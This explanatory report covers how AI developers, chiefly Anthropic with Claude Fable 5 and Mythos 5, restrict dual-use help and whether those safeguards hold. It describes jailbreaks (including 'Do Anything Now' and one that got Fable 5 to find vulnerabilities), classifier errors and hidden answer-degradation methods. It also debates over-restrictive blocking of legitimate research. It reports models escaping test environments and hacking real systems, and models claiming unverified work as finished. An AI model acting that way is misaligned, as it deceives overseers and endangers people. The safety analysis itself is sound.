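# Restricting AI Help with Dual-Use Research, and Whether the Safeguards Hold

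## What AI developers restrict, and the terms of the dispute

Large language models are AI systems that respond to requests in ordinary language. The strongest can write and repair software, digest scientific literature and work through long technical tasks with little supervision. Developers have long trained these models to refuse some requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions, but in 2026 they began to withhold much more. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reserves much of its strongest models' expert help in cybersecurity and biology for people and organizations it has vetted. OpenAI has a similar arrangement for its models with strong hacking skills, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. In June 2026 Anthropic also restricted help with building frontier models, meaning AI models about as capable as the best in existence.

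Safeguards are measures against misuse. They include training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring accounts, and deciding who gets access. Critics dispute whether some of these safeguards are needed and how strong they are.

### Why the same request can come from a defender or an attacker

Help is dual-use when it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. The plainest cases are in cybersecurity. If a model is asked to find the security flaws in a large body of code, the engineer who maintains the code can use the answer to fix them, and an intruder can use it to break in. Mozilla has worked with Anthropic throughout 2026 to harden its Firefox browser by searching for flaws this way, according to a Mozilla engineer quoted in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Until Mozilla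 fixed those flaws, they would have been just as useful to someone planning to attack Firefox users.

Biology has long had the same problem. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) notes that to make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research that isolated the components of snake venom that make human blood pressure crash. More recently, in Anthropic's own testing, its model Mythos 5 outperformed specialized protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus shell used in gene therapy. Gene-therapy companies want this skill, but Anthropic warns that it could also help someone design a dangerous virus, though the company concedes that shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting.

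In machine learning, even a well-meaning user can cause harm. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* described how a Claude model rewrote low-level chip code, known as kernels, for seven open-source biology models. They ran up to 2.5 times faster, and the estimated computing cost of some large genetic analyses fell by 30 to 60%. Academic labs can seldom afford the engineers who do such work. Yet Help Net Security reported that Anthropic deliberately limited the next version's gains in optimizing kernels during training, because the skill could also accelerate AI development. Anthropic worries that a competent developer could build a powerful model and protect it badly, and checking that users mean well does not remove that risk.

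A model receives the text of a request and perhaps some account history, which reveal little about the user's purpose. Users can explain who they are, but an attacker can give the same explanation, and Anthropic says sophisticated actors already know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research.

### Filters, their errors, and jailbreaks

Developers enforce the limits mainly with classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests and answers and block the ones they flag. BGR's *Anthropic Dares You To Try To Jailbreak Claude AI* gives the example of a classifier that should allow a request for a mustard recipe but block one for a mustard gas recipe. Those requests are easy to tell apart because their wording differs, but a legitimate researcher and someone planning harm may send identical dual-use requests, so some mistakes are unavoidable.

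A false positive is a harmless request that the classifier blocks. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking Anthropic's model Fable 5 "What is protein?" set off its biology filter the day after release, though the question soon worked normally. A false negative is a harmful request that gets through. With a given classifier, a developer can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. Anthropic chose to accept more false positives. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of requests that the company believes are probably harmless but blocks anyway so that fewer harmful ones get through.

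Instead of refusing a flagged request, a system can pass it to a less capable model, which is called a fallback. In Anthropic's apps this happens automatically and the user sees a notice. Software developers who connect to the model through its main programming interface get a blocked request and a reason code by default, but can switch the fallback on. A fallback makes sense only if the weaker model would be of little use to an attacker. Under trusted access, the AI developer vets users and gives those who pass a version with fewer restrictions.

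A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text draws out forbidden answers to many different requests. Its example is "Do Anything Now", a prompt from the early days of ChatGPT that users could attach to almost any question. A narrow jailbreak works for only one or a few requests. The difference matters because an attack usually takes many steps, and someone with a narrow jailbreak has to find a new way past the safeguards for each one.

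Anthropic adds a milder category, the minor jailbreak, which reaches into the safety margin or slightly past it without unlocking the behavior the company most wants to prevent. It placed every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by the end of June 2026 in this category. The US government imposed export controls on the model in response to one of them. Because Anthropic set the margin itself, outsiders need to check its judgment that a breach stayed within it.

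### Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They are two configurations of one model, with the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine what a model can do. Fable 5 is the public version and has extra safeguards. Mythos 5 has some of those safeguards lifted, and Anthropic gave it first to members of Project Glasswing, a group of vetted organizations that defend critical software. Anthropic has kept the pairing in later versions, most recently Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

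Fable 5 has the abilities of Mythos 5, but safeguards limit how people can use them. If those safeguards fail completely, the public will have unrestricted access to those abilities.

At launch Anthropic restricted Fable 5 in four areas:

- Cybersecurity. The classifiers covered the writing of exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) and offensive work more broadly, and they also stopped many requests to find flaws. Since version 5.1, Anthropic has let users search for vulnerabilities. It still redirects exploit writing, penetration testing (trial break-ins that a system's owner has authorized) and the scanning of compiled programs for flaws.
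- Biology and chemistry. Most requests in these fields went to the weaker model. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the biology classifier and measured about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in its own tests. Everyday health and classroom questions gained most. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed off limits.
- Distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Anthropic argues that such a copy can spread the abilities without the safeguards. It also has an obvious commercial interest in preventing copies.
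- Frontier LLM development, Anthropic's name for work such as pretraining pipelines (the systems that put a new model through its first and largest round of training), the infrastructure that spreads training over many machines, and the design of AI chips.

Anthropic described its restriction on help with frontier LLM development in the *System Card* (2026), the long technical document that accompanied the release, but not in the launch announcement. It at first planned to weaken the answers without telling the user, but dropped that plan within two days.

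Anthropic reported that fallbacks of any kind occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure averages over all users, most of whom never ask about viruses or exploits, so it doesn't measure how often virologists or penetration testers encountered fallbacks.

Professionals in the restricted fields can apply for Mythos through two trusted access schemes, the Cyber Verification Program and the Life Sciences Verification Program. Neither is designed for machine-learning researchers.

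### How safety frameworks tie safeguards to capabilities

The restrictions grew out of written policies in which developers promise stronger safeguards for more dangerous models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compared twelve of these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve include safeguards on deployed models, and nine set capability thresholds. In rough outline, a developer works out how a model could contribute to severe harm, specifies the ability it would need, tests each new model for that ability, and adds protections once a model has it. The most common concerns are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

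These tests measure uplift, which is how much a model adds to what a person could do with the other tools available. A model that only repeats what is in a textbook provides little uplift, even if the material is alarming.

Under Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for example, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns novel weapons. Under Anthropic's June 2026 definition, a model reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts whose absence is now the main barrier, so that a well-funded team could do without a world-leading specialist it would otherwise have to recruit.

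Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1, while admitting that it is hard to be fully confident either way. Its protections for that level include real-time classifiers, controls on who is exempt from them, payments to outsiders who find holes, and security against theft of the weights. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 falls short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". The model was weak at open-ended ideas and at recovering from serious mistakes, but Anthropic thought it could probably speed up an expert team. In one chemical trial, seven chemists with doctorates used the model and three used only the internet. Anthropic reports significant uplift over the internet-only group, but a control group of three is too small to show much about the size of the effect.

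The biology restrictions on Fable 5 therefore go further than the thresholds required. Anthropic added the new classifiers because it was worried about a model that it said had not crossed CB-2. The caution may well be sensible, but it means outsiders cannot use the threshold to predict when a restriction will come. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic that the newest model is still below CB-2 but complains that nobody knows what test result would have put it above. Anthropic has also changed the threshold. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the changes to its policy.

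The link between test results and the restriction is weaker still for frontier LLM development. Anthropic has a threshold for models that automate or dramatically accelerate research, and it judged that Mythos 5 had not reached it. Its stated reason for the restriction is instead that Claude might speed up other developers who lack comparable safeguards, and it says it remains uncertain how severe that risk is. No test result supports this restriction the way the weapons trials support the biology filter, so Anthropic has to justify it by argument.

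### Whether a restriction is justified, and whether it holds

Whether a restriction is justified and whether it holds are separate questions, but people in the dispute often answer one with evidence about the other. Whether it is justified depends on how much the blocked help would add to a malicious user's ability to cause harm, how bad that harm could be, and what legitimate users lose. Whether it holds depends on how much skill, time and money an attacker needs to get around it. A filter could be unbreakable but pointless because any search engine provides the same information, or it could guard against a grave danger and still be bypassed in an afternoon.

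The jailbreak that led to the export controls shows how whether a safeguard works can be confused with whether it is needed. Researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite safeguards meant to prevent this. Anthropic replied that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. If so, the lapse did little harm, and it is fair to ask why Fable 5 should have blocked the work. But the filter still missed something that Anthropic had built it to catch. By September Anthropic had stopped blocking the search for vulnerabilities.

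### Chronology, 2025–2026

- February 2025: Anthropic invites the public to break its new classifiers, after more than 180 researchers had failed to find a universal jailbreak, as BGR reported.
- January 2026: Anthropic reports over 1,700 hours of attacks on an improved system without a universal jailbreak, according to CNAS.
- April 2026: Anthropic releases Claude Mythos Preview to Project Glasswing members only.
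- June 9, 2026: Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners.
- June 12 to July 1, 2026: Anthropic suspends both models under US export controls, then restores Fable 5 after the government lifts them.
- August 7, 2026: Anthropic narrows Fable 5's biology filter.
- November 9, 2026: Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.
- November 30, 2026: Anthropic postpones training its next model from November to January to strengthen safeguards and security, as reported by Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, and Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

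## The arguments for and against withholding help with frontier machine-learning research

Anthropic restricts help with building frontier language models because it worries about the pace of AI development. An explanation of how to spread a training run over thousands of chips harms nobody by itself, but it could speed up a developer with weak safeguards. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that critics were calling the policy anti-scientific and monopolistic within hours of the model's release. Much of their anger was about Anthropic's plan to hide the limits from users, which it soon dropped, but their objections to the restriction itself still need an answer.

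### Anthropic's case, step by step

Anthropic gave its reasons in section 1.5 of the Fable 5 system card, where they take up one paragraph, and in section 6.1 of its February 2026 Risk Report, a periodic assessment of the dangers its models pose. It did not number its premises, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI models speed up the work of building new AI models.
2. Other developers would gain that speed if they could use Anthropic's strongest model for the work.
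3. Some of those developers would end up with models as dangerous as Anthropic's and weaker safeguards.
4. Anthropic's terms of service already forbid customers to build competing models with Claude, but the terms restrain only customers who obey them.
5. Anthropic therefore needs a technical limit, which also works on customers who would break the terms.

At launch, Anthropic explicitly cited "the ability of recent models to accelerate their own development". Two days later, it revised the passage, dropping that phrase and referring readers to the Risk Report.

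The Risk Report offers less support for withholding help than one would expect. It lists the ways Anthropic might be helping other developers. They could distill its models, learn from leaks or from studying its releases, or benefit from the investment and chip production that its success encourages. The list does not include customers who use Claude as an engineer. The general worry applies to them too, but Anthropic did not estimate how much a rival would gain this way.

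Anthropic also wrote that it "isn't obvious" whether faster AI development raises or lowers risk overall, and gave reasons on both sides in a footnote. Faster development leaves less time to study models that are capable enough to be informative but not yet very dangerous, to improve safety practices, and for society to adapt or regulate. But it may preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states. If development is faster, advanced AI may also arrive while developers still use something like today's training methods, which Anthropic thinks are less likely than some alternatives to produce dangerous goals. It may also arrive before computing hardware becomes so plentiful that progress accelerates even more.

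These reasons matter because the restriction does good only if slowing other developers is good on balance. The point about democracies, for instance, supports slowing developers in authoritarian states but counts against slowing American ones. Anthropic doesn't distinguish between the two in its description of the classifier.

Restricting help with frontier LLM development has a second, less noticed benefit described in the system card. It gives other companies that train frontier models less reason to rely on Fable 5 for important research. Whatever one thinks about the pace of AI, this reduces the risk that a Claude model with bad goals could sabotage that research. Anthropic thinks such sabotage is unlikely, since its tests found no consistent goals of that kind, though it mentions anecdotally that its models tend to view Anthropic and its leadership more favorably than they view other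 frontier developers. It also admits that it is much less able to monitor other companies' use of Claude than its own.

### How much Claude speeds up AI development

The claim that models speed up AI development has more evidence than the rest of the argument, and that evidence changed considerably between June and November 2026.

Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's safety framework, a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress that probably results from automating research. In practice, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling of the pace of progress that it can attribute to AI.

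In June Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did neither. The company based its conclusion about replacing staff mainly on its own experience with the model. It used Claude to search 886 everyday work sessions for mistakes that a competent employee would not make. In 41 of them the model had stated an unchecked guess as fact, and in 16 it had reported work as finished or verified when it wasn't. In one session an engineer asked the model to monitor a software release. It checked for only one type of error and reported that all was well, and when the problem came to light it undercounted the errors by a factor of 20. Such an assistant can still be very useful to an engineer, but it needs supervision.

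The published evidence on acceleration came from an index that combines many benchmark results into one number. Mythos 5 scored 161.3 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, scored 158.9. Both were a similar distance above the trend line of earlier models. If AI were making each generation arrive faster than the last, that distance should have grown, so Anthropic inferred a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. Two scores are weak evidence for that inference, particularly as their 95% intervals overlap heavily. Anthropic also reported that unpublished internal measures showed a meaningful speed-up, mostly in engineering work rather than research judgment, but "well short of" a doubling.

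METR tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. Yet it sometimes misread subtle instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. But the tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, and METR relied partly on information from Anthropic. METR wrote that a more confident judgment would require more time and access.

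None of this contradicts the restriction. A model could speed up research by a third while remaining far below the threshold, and a competitor would still value that speedup. METR had made a related objection to the February Risk Report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), saying that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

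A partial speed-up is hard to measure, though, and self-reports are unreliable. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that respondents credited AI tools with raising the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the measure, and its speed by 3 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, and METR suspects this is because they remembered earlier studies in which people overestimated how much AI had sped them up.

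Anthropic's assessments shifted over the summer. In July it still judged that its new model Opus 5 had not crossed the threshold. In the August Risk Report it repeated that the pace had not doubled, but added that "we are less confident in this assessment" than before, SiliconANGLE reported. On September 1, in the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic described the newer model's contribution to its research as in line with current trends. Later that month, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, it put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in the card for Opus 5.5.

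METR published a much more detailed study on November 5, after its researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved on the company's benchmark index at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Allowing for other sources of error, METR thought the true figure for well-specified tasks could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty.

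On a simple reading of those numbers, AI alone had raised Anthropic's pace to about 1.7 times the old rate, though the uncertainty easily includes a doubling. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought Anthropic had already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but found it "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research. He promised an analysis of where the company stood against its own policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

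Readers have several reasons to discount METR's estimate. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real progress, and growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. Outsiders also cannot check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, but the companies it works with give it access and free use of their models, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes. METR's team also disagreed about parts of the analysis.

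Even with those discounts, the evidence of a substantial speed-up was much stronger in November than in June. Anthropic imposed the restriction when its public evidence was weakest. It may have known more than it published, but critics had only the published evidence to judge.

### What other developers would gain

METR measured how much AI helps Anthropic. A rival using Fable 5 might gain a good deal less.

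One reason is that the best models for the work are not publicly available. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that unreleased systems, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, were behind the acceleration METR found. Anthropic finished training them between July and October. In informal polls, employees said the most capable model made them about 12 times as productive, roughly double their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence, and a speed-up for one employee does not carry over to a whole company. Still, the polls suggest that much of the benefit came from models no customer could use. Mowshowitz concedes that if the graph shows only public models, one can argue that progress jumped once with Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace.

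Another reason is that a user whom Fable 5 blocks can still get substantial help elsewhere, including from Anthropic's own older models. One of the research tests in the June system card measures how much a model can speed up the training of a small language model. Mythos 5 sped it up by a factor of about 70 on average. Opus 4.8, which answers the blocked requests, reached 33, and the older Opus 4.7, also generally available, reached 51. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8's best attempts came close to those of Opus 4.7, and that it usually stopped after one round of further improvement, though a persistent engineer could presumably tell it to keep going.

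By this measure, the restriction withheld a moderate advantage. The measure is poor because recent models have passed the highest human benchmarks on nearly all of these research tests, and Anthropic no longer relies on the tests to judge risk. A small gap on a short task could also become a large one over a project lasting weeks. But Anthropic has published no better evidence of what the restriction withholds.

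Other companies' models raise the same difficulty. If a rival's model is nearly as good and its owner lets anyone use it to build training systems, a determined developer can get around Anthropic's restriction by switching models. The restriction has more effect if the other leading companies impose similar limits. The strength of Anthropic's argument therefore depends on whether OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI restrict outsiders' machine-learning work by technical means, by contract or not at all. Anthropic doesn't discuss this in section 1.5 of the system card or section 6.1 of the Risk Report. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are even harder to restrict because users can remove their filters.

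The largest rivals have an even simpler substitute in their own models. OpenAI has said it is making strong progress toward an AI researcher, which it aims to have by March 2028, according to The Indian Express. A small laboratory may badly want Claude's help but lack the computing power to train a frontier model. The restriction should matter most to developers in between, which have plenty of chips and engineers but no model as good as Claude. Understanding AI guessed that Anthropic had rivals of this sort in mind, especially Chinese ones. Anthropic does not name any country or company in its published reasons.

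### Whether other developers protect their models less well

Anthropic wrote that other developers might build dangerous systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". This is almost certainly true of at least one of them, but the restriction applies to everyone outside Anthropic, including any developer whose safeguards are as good as Anthropic's or better.

Those developers are hard to identify. METR compared twelve companies' safety policies and found that all of them included safeguards on deployed models, but a written policy is weak evidence of how well a company carries it out. Johnson reports that in summer 2026 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped from internal testing environments, and that some of them hacked into real systems, so these incidents don't produce a clear ranking either. Anthropic responded to such incidents by raising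 its estimate of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

If weak safeguards are the real concern, Anthropic could vet laboratories as it vets virologists and penetration testers, and give full access to those that protect their models well. Neither of its trusted access schemes does this. Anthropic would then be deciding which competitors were responsible enough to buy its product, so an independent body would be a more credible judge.

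### Why Anthropic does not rely on its contract

Contract terms stop only the customers who follow them. Anthropic can close the account of a customer who uses Claude to build a competing model, but by the time it notices, the customer has already had the help. A classifier avoids this delay because it acts before the answer is sent.

The terms and the classifier apply slightly different rules, because the terms forbid a purpose, building a competing model, while the classifier looks for subjects such as pretraining. A university group that studies how pretraining works may trigger the classifier even if it has no intention of competing with anyone. A competitor could break the terms by using Claude for ordinary programming in support of a new model, and the classifier might not flag it. Anthropic expects the vast majority of AI research to be unaffected. Critics feared that academics would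 be unable to benchmark the model or do research in the public interest, according to Understanding AI.

The technical limit also has to work against the people Anthropic has in mind, who by its own account are the ones most willing to break the rules. Honest customers will usually accept the weaker model when a request is blocked, but a determined competitor will look for a way around the block, so a classifier that is easy to evade will mainly slow down customers who would have obeyed the contract anyway. Whether the restriction is needed is a separate question from how strong it is, but the last step of Anthropic's argument holds only if the limit is reasonably strong.

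### How the restriction differs from those on weapons

With weapons such as pathogens, a single answer could help one person contribute to a catastrophe, so a filter that stops nine attempts in ten may still be inadequate. Help with machine-learning research adds up more gradually. A classifier that blocks nine-tenths of the useful help a rival seeks removes most of the speed-up, and the remaining tenth does no special damage. Anthropic could therefore let more of the requests it wants to stop get through in this area than in biology, in order to block fewer harmless ones.

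At launch it did not obviously take advantage of this. Anthropic wrote that it had prioritized robustness and coverage for its new classifiers in general to release Fable 5 sooner, and that it would improve their precision later.

People also disagree about whether faster AI research is harmful, whereas nearly everyone accepts that a company should block instructions for building a weapon such as a new pathogen. Faster research brings benefits that Anthropic acknowledges and even advertises, and whether research is moving too fast depends on contested judgments about future systems, international competition and how quickly governments can act. A company that blocks help with pretraining is therefore deciding a disputed policy question for its customers.

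The two also differ commercially. Anthropic gains no advantage over OpenAI by turning away a virologist, and it loses a customer. Refusing to help a company that is training a rival model holds back a competitor. Any revenue lost that way would be small, because Anthropic expected the restriction to affect about 0.03% of its traffic, according to Goldman.

### The commercial motive

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, wrote that the policy "massively and profoundly raises the status" of the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. The timing did not help Anthropic, which had confidentially filed for a stock market listing just over a week before the release, as Goldman notes.

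The suspicion is reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether the restriction is a good idea, because a measure that profits a company can also reduce risk. There is also some evidence that Anthropic did not invent the concern to justify the restriction. It had written about accelerating less careful developers in February, four months before Fable 5 came out, and conceded in the same passage that its own existence might be making the problem worse.

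Anthropic's later conduct is consistent with both motives. McCandlish defended the cuts to METR's November report by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them might provide "a roadmap for others to go faster", as quoted by ETV Bharat. Both reasons could well be true, but outsiders cannot tell which one motivated the cuts, because a company interested only in its lead would have made the same ones.

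The motives would lead Anthropic to act differently if it had to give something up. A company that cared only about its competitive position would restrict others and exempt itself, whereas one worried about the pace of AI would also slow its own research or support rules that bound everyone equally. Taken alone, the restriction on Fable 5 fits the competitive motive, and Jeremy Howard, who heads the nonprofit research group Fast AI, based his criticism on this asymmetry.

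### Whether the leading laboratory should abstain

Howard argued that Anthropic had done the opposite of what safety required. He said the company with the best model was letting itself use it for frontier research while stopping others from doing so. He expected the frontier to keep advancing and the gap in power between Anthropic and everyone else to widen.

His argument is very strong if the aim is to slow the overall pace of AI. The leading developer sets the frontier, and slowing its followers doesn't slow it down, except perhaps by reducing the pressure on it to hurry. METR's later finding that Anthropic's own progress had roughly doubled, largely through AI, strengthens the argument. By August the company also had an internal model apparently stronger than Mythos that it did not plan to release, and it was not slowing development broadly, as Axios reported. Its researchers were therefore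 working with a better tool than any customer could buy, and customers could not use even Mythos for the same kind of work.

Anthropic has a better defense if the aim is to limit how many developers reach a dangerous level of capability, and how soon. Holding back the followers serves that aim even if the leader continues at full speed. But keeping dangerous capabilities in fewer hands is the same outcome as the concentration of power that Howard objects to. People who trust Anthropic less will prefer to describe it as concentrating power.

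Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, raised a different objection to concentration. He argued that it slows scientific and technological progress and is bad for humanity on balance, and he gave cancer and Alzheimer's research as examples of what would suffer. His examples fit the biology filter better than the limit on frontier LLM development, which targets a narrow range of engineering work. They do apply to that limit when medical researchers need to build large new models, because a badly tuned classifier could hinder that work.

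Anthropic makes its case for not abstaining from AI-assisted research in the February Risk Report, where it discusses the benefits of its position. It argues that a company at the frontier can develop safety practices under real commercial conditions, make them cheap enough for others to adopt, and speak to governments with an authority it would otherwise lack. Anthropic says it does not want to keep this position "at all costs", but that the opportunity was hard to win and would be hard to regain. If Anthropic alone gave up AI-assisted research, the argument goes, companies with worse practices would take the lead and the frontier would advance anyway.

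This is a serious reply, but any company that believes it is more responsible than its rivals can make it. It also relies on an assumption about how much ground a company would lose by pausing. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has claimed that holding Mythos back from February to June probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. If so, restraint sets a company back significantly, yet Anthropic had shown some restraint before it restricted anyone else's research.

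In November, Anthropic moved slightly toward Howard's position. Besides postponing its next training run, it said it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* notes that this is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommended in the same essay. He said the company might lengthen the wait over time. The wait is also far less restrictive than what Anthropic asked of its customers in June, since the system card set no date after which they could use Fable 5 for frontier LLM development.

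Tech Trenches, a skeptical technology newsletter, doubts that the self-imposed limits mean much. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the training run or will see when it begins. The 14-day rule exempts work on alignment, security and safety, and Anthropic decides which projects qualify. Weeks before Amodei's essay, the company's stock market filing had disclosed a delay of more than a month, in a section warning investors that safety measures might slow it down relative to competitors. The newsletter takes the timing as a sign of marketing, but admits that the filing also makes the delay more believable, because making false statements to investors is legally risky.

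Outside evaluators could deal with part of this objection. Anthropic has given staff from METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture "employee-like access" to its models, according to Johnson. These evaluators could in principle check whether researchers respect a 14-day wait. But their reports will be of limited use to the public if Anthropic removes as much from them as it did from METR's.

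A rule that applied to every frontier developer would answer Howard more fully than anything Anthropic can do alone. Amodei has called for legislation along these lines and suggested that a federal standards center could decide when a pause in training is warranted. Johnson reports that he also made clear that Anthropic would not stand by while competitors overtook it. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported his earlier appeal for a voluntary slowdown, according to The Indian Express, but Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it. Until such a rule exists, Anthropic decides how fast its own research goes and how much its models may help competitors.

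## Hidden limits on AI research in Claude Fable 5, and their reversal

When first released, Fable 5 gave weakened answers to requests that Anthropic's system judged to be about frontier LLM development, with no indication to users. Anthropic soon stopped hiding the restriction but kept it in place.

### How the first version worked

Anthropic disclosed the limit only in the system card, in what Goldman called a paragraph "buried" in 319 pages. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about language models, quoted the original wording, which Anthropic has since replaced. The company wrote that the safeguards "will not be visible to the user" and that Fable 5 would not fall back to a different model. The system would instead make Claude less effective, by methods such as these:

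- Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives. The system might add an instruction or reword the request before the model processes it, while the user sees only the original.
- Steering vectors change the activations, the numbers a model computes while it works. A developer averages the activations from examples of some behavior, subtracts the average from examples without it, and then adds or removes the difference as the model writes, to strengthen or weaken that behavior.
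- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning is extra training that leaves almost all of a model's weights alone and adjusts or adds a small number. It can produce an add-on that makes the model worse at one kind of task, which a developer can switch on for some requests and leave off for the rest.

Anthropic gave these as examples. It did not say which of them it used or how much worse the answers became.

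Anthropic expected the limit to affect 0.03% of traffic, which would have come mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organizations. If nearly all of it came from 0.1% of organizations, and they used Claude about as much as everyone else, the limit would have weakened the responses to roughly 30% of their requests. They were probably heavier users than average, which would lower the share, but some laboratories could still have run into the limit routinely.

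### The case for hiding the limit

People who try to get past a safeguard work largely by trial and error. When they see a block notice, they know the attempt failed and can change the request and try again. Automated attacks can use the same signal many times over. If attackers instead get a slightly worse answer, they have to judge its quality, which is slow and uncertain. With training code, they might notice the difference only after an expensive run.

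Anthropic made a similar argument when it apologized. In a post on X that Willison (2026) quoted the next day, the company wrote that "visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust", and that making them robust takes time. It said it could target hidden safeguards more narrowly, which let it release the model quickly with very few false positives.

Anthropic did not explain why hiding a safeguard lets it be narrower, but a likely reason is that a hidden safeguard needs a smaller safety margin. Attackers who can see the limit can reword a request until it just gets through, so the developer also has to block requests that only resemble the ones it wants to stop. If attackers can't tell what is blocked, the developer can block fewer of these similar requests, so hiding the limit may have spared some ordinary users from triggering it by mistake.

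It is much less clear how well the limit would have worked against a serious competitor. Competitors could read in the system card that the limit existed. A company that trains frontier models also routinely tests changes to its training code, so it is better placed than an academic or a small start-up to notice poor suggestions. But it would never have seen the full-strength model's answers to the same questions, and it might have concluded that Fable 5 was just weak at this kind of work. In its explanation, Anthropic cites no test that would settle the question.

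### The case against it

Goldman reported that Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models "in an under the table fashion". The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* reported that Dean Ball called the covert approach "shockingly hostile". They felt betrayed, but they also had practical reasons to object.

On its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, Anthropic asks people whose legitimate work keeps getting blocked to send feedback, and explains that their reports help it narrow the safeguards. Users could not have sent useful reports about the hidden limit because they didn't know it existed. Anthropic's claim of very few false positives therefore rested on its own measurements, and the people harmed by any mistakes could not contradict it.

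Hidden limits also make test results hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks. It could also report the likely reason for the gap, because in 20.9% of Fable 5's trials a visible safeguard was triggered and Opus 4.8 finished the task. Outsiders who run the same test can count these fallbacks themselves. If the limit were hidden, they would see only the lower score and might blame the model, the task or their own setup. Similarly, researchers who used the model for a training experiment that failed could not tell whether the idea was bad or the system had weakened the code. They would also have paid for any weakened code, a worry that Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* mentions.

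The uncertainty also affects people whose requests the system never touched, and the figure of 0.03% of traffic doesn't count them. It is unclear exactly what counts as frontier LLM development, and someone studying how training makes models safer may work with much the same code as someone building a rival product. If neither can tell whether the limit applies to them, both have reason to distrust every answer.

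A developer can also widen a hidden limit without anyone noticing. *Notes on Inference Integrity*, by the research group Forethought, discusses this danger as part of its treatment of changes that a company makes to a model's behavior at inference time, while the model is answering requests. A company can introduce or withdraw such changes quickly and apply them to a small group or even one person. Users might notice that a model had become worse at something, but would struggle to tell a new restriction from an ordinary flaw.

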